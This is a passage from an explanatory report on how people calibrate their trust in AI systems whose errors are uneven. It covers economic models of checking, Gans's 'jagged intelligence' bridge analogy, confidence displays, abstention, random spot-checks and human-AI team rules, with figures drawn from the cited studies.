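Here p_w is the worker's success rate, p_a is the AI's, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an AI error and redoes the task. Raising φ takes effort, and the worker bears more of that burden than the employer does.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The example's other values allow for workers of different speeds. The outcomes for one fairly slow worker are as follows.

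| | Success rate | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task alone | 75% | 6.3 |
| Poor checker uses the AI and doesn't check | 65% | 4.9 |
| Good checker uses the AI and checks | 79% | 8.1 |

Both workers are better off using the AI. For the poor checker, looking for errors takes more effort than it is worth, so the best choice is to accept everything. The employer then gets worse work than before, even though the worker knows the AI's exact error rate.

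In this model, a tiny difference in checking ability or in the AI's accuracy can also switch a worker from doing every task by hand to giving every task to the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's model of projection also predicts all-or-nothing use, but as the result of a mistaken belief. An employer who sees staff accepting everything the AI produces can't tell from that alone whether they misunderstand the AI or just don't find checking worthwhile.

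Huang and colleagues cite laboratory and workplace research that fits part of their model, though they don't test the model on workers. People tend to rely on AI advice more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI is less accurate. This can still be consistent with human projection, which leads people to expect more AI failures on hard tasks. Someone who expects the AI to do somewhat worse on a hard task may expect to do much worse on it themselves, and so have good reason to want its help.

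### Why an average can understate the risk

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, compares a user who knows an AI's average score, but not where it is weak, to someone crossing a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the AI gets exactly right, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to guess from its nearest knowledge. Long planks sag more, so the walker is in most danger in the middle of a long plank, far from any task the AI gets exactly right.

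The bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But the walker spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would cross if they used the engineer's figure and refuse if they used their own. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers wait, on average, longer than half the average gap between buses, since more of them arrive during the long gaps.

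In the full model, the pylons fall at random along a line, and the correct answer changes unpredictably from one task to the next. The AI's expected squared error averages X/6 across a gap of length X between pylons. Because the pylons are placed at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, so the user experiences twice the error that the average gap would suggest.

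The conclusion depends on how the test samples tasks. A test that weighted each span equally would give 5 metres, while one that drew its questions from what users ask would give 6.8 metres, which would not mislead users. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If most people ask common questions, and developers have plenty of training data for those, users will spend more time on the short spans, and an average score could overstate their risk.

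### More pylons, same proportions

Doubling the number of pylons throughout the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves the average span to 2.5 metres and the walker's average to 3.4. The walker's average is still 1.36 times the average span, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. In this sense, a larger model can be more accurate everywhere and just as uneven as before.

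However, the bridge's safety does not depend on relative unevenness. The walker who refused to cross at 6.8 metres but would accept up to 6 can now cross without worrying. The result is therefore compatible with the view that easy errors will become too rare to matter, though this would happen because all errors had become rarer.

The proportions also stay the same only because the new pylons are placed without regard to where the gaps are. A developer who can add only one pylon to each pair of spans does much better by putting it in the middle of the 8-metre span.

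| New spans | Average span | Average for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 8 metres | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2, 4 and 4 metres | 3.3 | 3.6 |

A test that weights every span equally would give these two improvements the same score, although only one of them helps the walker much. Developers competing on such a test have little reason to fix the worst gaps first. Gans offers no data on whether this happens, but it could plausibly make scores rise faster than users' experience improves.

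### Learning where the gaps are

Users could avoid the long spans if they knew where they were. Gans models a user who tries to find out by testing the AI on one task after another, always choosing the task they are least sure about. The user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. After t tests, the user's greatest remaining uncertainty about any task, m, satisfies

m ≤ 4 × s² × γ / (t − t₀)

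where s² is the noise in each test result, γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map, and t₀ is the number of tests it takes to bring the uncertainty down to the level of the noise.

How quickly this limit falls depends mainly on how many features of a task affect the AI's reliability. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests if two features matter and about 32 times as many if eight do. Someone who uses an AI to fill in the same form every day can therefore learn its weaknesses much faster than someone who asks it about anything at all.

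Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, which is somewhat misleading because the formula caps the user's remaining uncertainty. It guarantees a minimum pace of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning. Still, this imaginary user is much more diligent than most real ones, who don't set out to test an AI where they trust it least. In a hospital or a law firm, such tests on live work could be dangerous.

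### Systems that people stop using

Caution can also keep users from learning that an AI has improved. In Gans's model, a careful user gives the AI only tasks they are confident it can do, and sees results only for those. If a new version gets much better at other tasks, the user has no way of finding out and keeps avoiding them, which Gans calls the abstention trap.

Users who have stopped giving an AI certain tasks may still find out that it has improved. If it gets better at a task they still give it, they may try it on something slightly different and expand from there. Someone who gave up on a chatbot entirely after a ridiculous answer would not see that improvement.

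How much a user loses by giving up on an AI system depends on what it could have done. A consultant who stopped using GPT-4 after it failed on the brand case would avoid similar mistakes but lose the 32 percent improvement in quality on work like the shoe launch. It would be better to stop using it only for cases that depend on details in interviews, if the consultant could work out that those details were the problem.

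Gans assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything, so users in the model gain nothing by avoiding it for longer than necessary. Real updates sometimes introduce new errors, as in the example of Marvin and the red squares. A user who waits before trusting a new version may miss some improvements but also avoid some mistakes.

### Evidence from working life

Most accounts of strange AI errors at work are anecdotes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention lawyers in New York who filed legal briefs citing six cases that didn't exist. They also quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying it is easy to catch models making numerical errors or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The lawyers' case shows that an error got through, and Pichai's remark shows that such errors are well known, but neither shows whether anyone relied on AI less afterwards.

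Few studies measure what people did. One that does is the experiment with the parenting chatbot Dewey, where fewer people returned to the chatbot after seeing unreasonable mistakes, but very few people in either group returned.

There is also some evidence that AI's good performance makes professionals less careful. Mollick describes an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who used high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and their own judgement got worse. This fits the concern that people stop checking as errors become rarer, though the experiment concerned the AI's overall quality, not whether its errors were strange.

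The experiment with consultants took place inside a real firm, but it measured how they used an AI during one session, and they were not told when the AI had been wrong. To learn how unexpected errors affect reliance in medicine, law or software, researchers would need to follow professionals before and after they discovered such an error, and compare them with colleagues who had discovered a more ordinary error or none.

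Incident reports can't replace such a study, because they will contain many more cases of over-reliance than of under-reliance, regardless of which is more common. A false citation that reaches a court or a wrong dose that reaches a patient leaves a record, but there is no incident to report when a doctor stops using a helpful system after one absurd suggestion.

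## Ways to restore calibration

Schneier and Sanders see two ways to deal with AI's strange mistakes. Developers can try to build models whose mistakes are more like people's, or organisations can build checks that suit the mistakes AI makes.

Schneier and Sanders start from the checks that people already use on each other. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. Each of these habits targets a common human mistake, but rotation would do nothing for a language model, which doesn't get tired. Reviewers of human work also rely on errors clustering by topic and coming with signs of ignorance, and Schneier and Sanders say that AI errors do neither.

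Newer evidence qualifies both claims. AI errors do cluster, but not where people would look for them. In late 2026, the best models' errors on Humanity's First Exam fell in certain families of easy questions, and most involved vision. Some systems also give useful signs of doubt. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examined 13 image classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. The chosen label was correct more often when its probability was higher. Language models are less dependable in this respect, although most of those Barkan and colleagues tested predicted their own success better than chance.

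### Training models to fail where people expect

Developers already train chatbots on human ratings to make highly rated responses more likely. Schneier and Sanders suggest using similar methods to penalise a mistake more heavily when people can't make sense of it, but they don't report a test of this.

The closest evidence comes from vision. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one model to imitate people's choices, had it produce a much larger set of artificial judgements, and trained other models on those. One of these models had treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after the training it treated them as similar to other animals.

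The models' uncertainty also became more humanlike. The researchers treated the time people took to choose as a sign of how unsure they were. For pictures from broadly different categories, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.18, but after training the correlations were about 0.5. Accuracy improved too, by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify and people handle better, so making a model more humanlike doesn't have to make it less accurate. But the researchers didn't test whether users could predict the new models' errors, and choosing between photographs is very different from what people ask chatbots to do.

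The main objection is that humanlike errors are harder for people to correct. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 4 questions, so someone who could always pick the better answer would get about 96 right. If the AI fails on the same 20 questions as the person, that number falls to 80, and the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes.

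So humanlike errors are most useful when the user can check an answer some other way, such as with a reference book or a more expert colleague. When the user's own judgement is the only check, an AI with different weaknesses is safer. Checking with a second AI might not help much. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that different models' representations of pictures became more alike after the training. If their errors also became more alike, one model would be a poorer check on another.

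### Telling users where a system fails

Developers could warn people about the errors rather than change them. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 418 people and a program that classifies skin lesions. Five groups each got a different introduction to the program. The first four saw, respectively, no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones, and one of each. The fifth saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the program's output.

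This warning raised people's average rating of their trust in individual predictions to about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. No other difference between the introductions was reliable on this measure. Perhaps people saw the warning as a sign that the developers were honest, although the experiment can't show this.

Whether the extra trust was an improvement depends on how well the program did. The researchers compared trust with six measures of its performance, and the two groups' calibration differed reliably on only three of them. The warning also didn't identify which photographs the program was likely to get wrong, so people could use it to trust every prediction a little more or a little less, but not to decide which ones to doubt.

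An overall accuracy figure has the same weakness, and people may not use it well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, they got only 49.8 percent of the questions right, and explanations didn't help. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by copying its answers. The more confident participants were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed.

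Morris and colleagues propose giving users more detail through the jaggedness profile from which they calculate the index. This chart has a bar for each skill, showing how far the model is above or below the human average. Developers could publish it with a model's documentation or teach it through interactive tutorials. They could also design a model to decline requests in its weak areas and suggest a better model. Morris and colleagues concede that the profiles may confuse people, and they haven't tested them on users.

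One difficulty is choosing which skills to profile. Psychological theories offer ten to twenty broad abilities, while lists of work skills have between 232 and about 14,000 entries. Few people would read a profile with thousands of bars, but a short one would hide the weaknesses that matter most. A single bar for vision, for example, would average a model's good puzzle scores with its inability to follow a rope through a picture.

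The scale could also falsely reassure people. On the visual puzzles in the example, Gemini 3 Pro scored about half a standard deviation above the average person but still failed a quarter of them. Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how often the model fails, not how it compares with people.

Changing how a product looks would be simpler. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people were less likely to give an AI every task when it appeared as a "black box" rather than as a humanlike character. A less humanlike design may discourage people from assuming that an AI has human strengths, but they still wouldn't know what the AI's strengths are.

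### Showing confidence in each answer

Users can choose which answers to check by the AI's confidence score instead of by how hard the question is for humans. In the earlier example, checking the answers to the 50 hard questions caught only 10 of Assistant B's 20 errors. Now suppose B reports 95 percent confidence in 70 of its answers and 45 percent in the other 30, and that these figures match how often it is right. The 30 low-confidence answers will contain 16 or 17 of the errors on average, so the user can catch more errors with fewer checks, without guessing which questions the AI is likely to get wrong.

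For this to work, the scores have to separate good answers from bad ones. If B showed 80 percent confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. The numbers also have to be right. If B showed 99 percent where it should show 95, and 90 percent where it should show 45, the doubtful answers would still have the lower scores, but a user who checked only answers below 80 percent would check nothing and miss all 20 errors.

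Some research on users is encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy.

A larger test using a real language model's confidence scores was less successful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on words with lower confidence.

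Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent for those who saw no scores. Scores for each step made people check less. They followed links for 32 percent of the questions instead of 56 percent, and searched the web for 25 percent instead of 34 percent. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and all four groups got 62 to 66 percent of the questions right. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

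The poor quality of the scores is a likely reason. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for having good scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of current methods. Unreliable scores therefore led some users to check less. The model is old, and eight questions is a small sample, but the danger applies to any system whose confidence looks more precise than it is.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores improved the calibration of users' trust but not their decisions, because users couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. Someone who sees an accurate confidence score of 70 percent on each of ten answers should expect three errors. If they can't check the answers or do better themselves, they should still accept all ten, as they might have done without the scores.

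*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that users' confidence in their own judgement tends to move towards the confidence an AI displays. This helps overconfident users who are more confident than the AI, because it lowers their confidence, but harms overconfident users who are less confident than the AI, because it raises their confidence further.

A long explanation, like a high score, can raise people's trust in a model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

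### Declining to answer

A system could also give no answer when its confidence is low. In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 people decided whether sentences described a laptop or a jacket, with help from a fictitious program. The program was always right on 20 clear sentences. On 10 ambiguous ones, it gave the right label to one group, the wrong label to another and no label to a third.

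| What the program did on ambiguous sentences | Ambiguous sentences people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Gave the right label | 76% |
| Gave no label | 69% |
| Gave the wrong label | 42% |

Wrong labels lowered people's accuracy on ambiguous sentences from 69 percent to 42 percent, while correct labels raised it only to 76 percent. If a program labels a share *a* of these sentences correctly, and people react to each label as these groups did, they will get 76*a* + 42(1 − *a*) percent right. This is below 69 percent whenever *a* is less than about 0.79. People would therefore do better without labels from a program that is right on three-quarters of the ambiguous sentences, even though it is slightly more accurate than they are alone.

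Participants rated the program that sometimes gave no label about as competent and trustworthy as the others. Developers may therefore overestimate how much respect a system loses by admitting its limits. Participants were also often unaware of the labels' influence. More than half of those who received wrong labels said the labels hadn't affected their decisions.

However, this program withheld its label on sentences that people found ambiguous. To prevent errors on easy tasks, a system would have to decline tasks that look simple to the user. This might make it seem less competent, although users could often do those tasks themselves. The system would also have to recognise when it was likely to fail, and many current models' confidence is a poor guide to this.

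### Checking some answers at random

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users rarely verify a language model's output systematically. One simple way to do so is to check answers chosen at random, which doesn't require predicting where the errors are.

| Answers checked | Errors caught from Assistant A | Errors caught from Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 hard ones | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
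| 50 chosen at random | 10 of 20 on average | 10 of 20 on average |
| The 50 hard ones and 10 random easy ones | 19.2 of 20 on average | 12 of 20 on average |

Random checking catches about half of the errors wherever they are, usually between 6 and 14 of the 20. With A, this is much worse than checking the hard answers, and with B it is no better.

Random checking is more useful for finding out which kind of assistant the user has. A user who checks only hard answers will never discover that B makes errors on easy ones. If the user also checks 10 of the 50 easy answers at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 92 percent with B and 20 percent with A. A user who initially thought A and B equally likely could be about 91 percent sure of having A after finding no errors, or about 82 percent sure of having B after finding at least one. In the second case, the user could start checking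 more of the easy answers.

This works because B is wrong on a fifth of the easy tasks. When errors are rare, such small samples give little information. Users can make their checks more useful by concentrating them where the AI has failed before, such as on questions with pictures. They should also start the checks again after an update. None of this helps if the person checking can't recognise a wrong answer, which often happened in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

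### Testing every answer automatically

An automatic test can cover every answer because running it takes few resources. Schneier and Sanders recommend testing a model by asking it the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a repetition that people wouldn't tolerate. They also think making a model double-check its own work can help to some extent, but warn that the model may produce a plausible explanation for an absurd answer.

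Repeating a question helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets a question wrong one time in five, independently each time. If its first answer is wrong, two further attempts will both be wrong only 4 percent of the time, so the answers will disagree in at least 96 percent of these cases. Repetition also produces false alarms, since at least one of the two further attempts will disagree with a correct first answer 36 percent of the time. And when the same wrong answer comes back every time, the user may become more confident in it.

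Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built an automatic test for mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as calling a cat a dog. They left the original image classifier unchanged and added two small programs that examine the probabilities it assigns to each label. The first predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether the mistake is an ordinary one, such as confusing two breeds of cat, or a "non-human" one. If the mistake is predicted to be non-human, the system switches to the most probable label in the other category, for example from a breed of dog to a breed of cat.

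The system reduced "non-human" errors by 7.7 percent for pets, 12.6 percent for prostate tissue and 34.1 percent for skin lesions. It added less than 2 percent to the running time. But the program that looks for wrong answers often raised false alarms, and only about half of the prostate answers it flagged were wrong.

The label "non-human" also doesn't fit the medical images well, because there it means confusing benign with malignant, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these mistakes too. The system is therefore better evidence that software can catch serious errors than that it can catch strange ones. Correcting an error by switching to the other answer also requires that there be only two possible answers, which is seldom true for a chatbot.

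### Combining people and machines

People could also take over the answers that a machine is likely to get wrong, but such teams have a poor record. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The teams did better than both in only about 30 percent of cases.

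Liu and colleagues had more success with a fixed rule that left no choice to the user. The rule used an image classifier's answer if the classifier's confidence was above 0.6, and one person's answer otherwise. They tested it on a well-known set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Individual people labelled about 82 percent correctly. The 13 classifiers tested, which were trained on labels from people who made such mistakes, were right on 84.5 to 90.0 percent.

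| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | about 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84.5–90.0% |
| Classifier and one person | 89.2–92.7% |
| Majority vote of three people | 91.0% |

Adding a person improved every classifier, by between 2.7 and 5.1 points. Adding the most helpful second classifier improved them by only 1.1 to 2.4 points, even though every classifier was more accurate than a person. The gain was smaller because the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. People's accuracy hardly depended on the classifier's confidence, so they were still usually right on photographs where its confidence was low.

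One standard classifier scored 85.0 percent alone and 90.1 percent with a person under this rule. There was room for further improvement, since a perfect judge of which of the two to believe would have raised the score to 95.8 percent.

However, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than 8 of the 13 pairs of a classifier and a person, though it required three people for every photograph, while the rule needs one person for only the doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues also chose the 0.6 threshold after comparing results for several thresholds, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new photographs. Classifiers trained on correct labels do so well on these photographs that a person would add little.

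Both people and classifiers did worse on photographs that people took longer to label or disagreed about. How hard people found a photograph therefore helped predict the classifiers' errors, but the classifiers' own confidence was a better guide to when a person should take over.

The rule depends on people and machines making different mistakes, which isn't always the case. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who makes forecasts and can adjust them using an AI's, but doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. In their basic model, the person can be certain of benefiting only if

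γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's (a measure of how far they err in the same direction), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and v is 0.2, γ must be below 0.1, or the AI's help becomes risky. For a better forecaster, with a v of 0.05, γ must be below 0.025, so the AI's errors can resemble theirs even less.

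Byun and Wilder then compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Part of the first figure probably reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Still, compared with people's own forecasts adjusted for their usual errors, cautiously combining the two sets of forecasts gave no measurable improvement on the events and a very small one on the experiments.

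Byun and Wilder also tried prompts designed to make GPT-5 think differently from people. Only one, which asked the model to argue against the obvious view, produced errors that ran opposite to people's, and it did so only on the social science experiments. The correlation there fell from 0.22 to −0.34. GPT-5's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with people's reduced the average squared error by about 6 percent compared with using people's adjusted forecasts alone.
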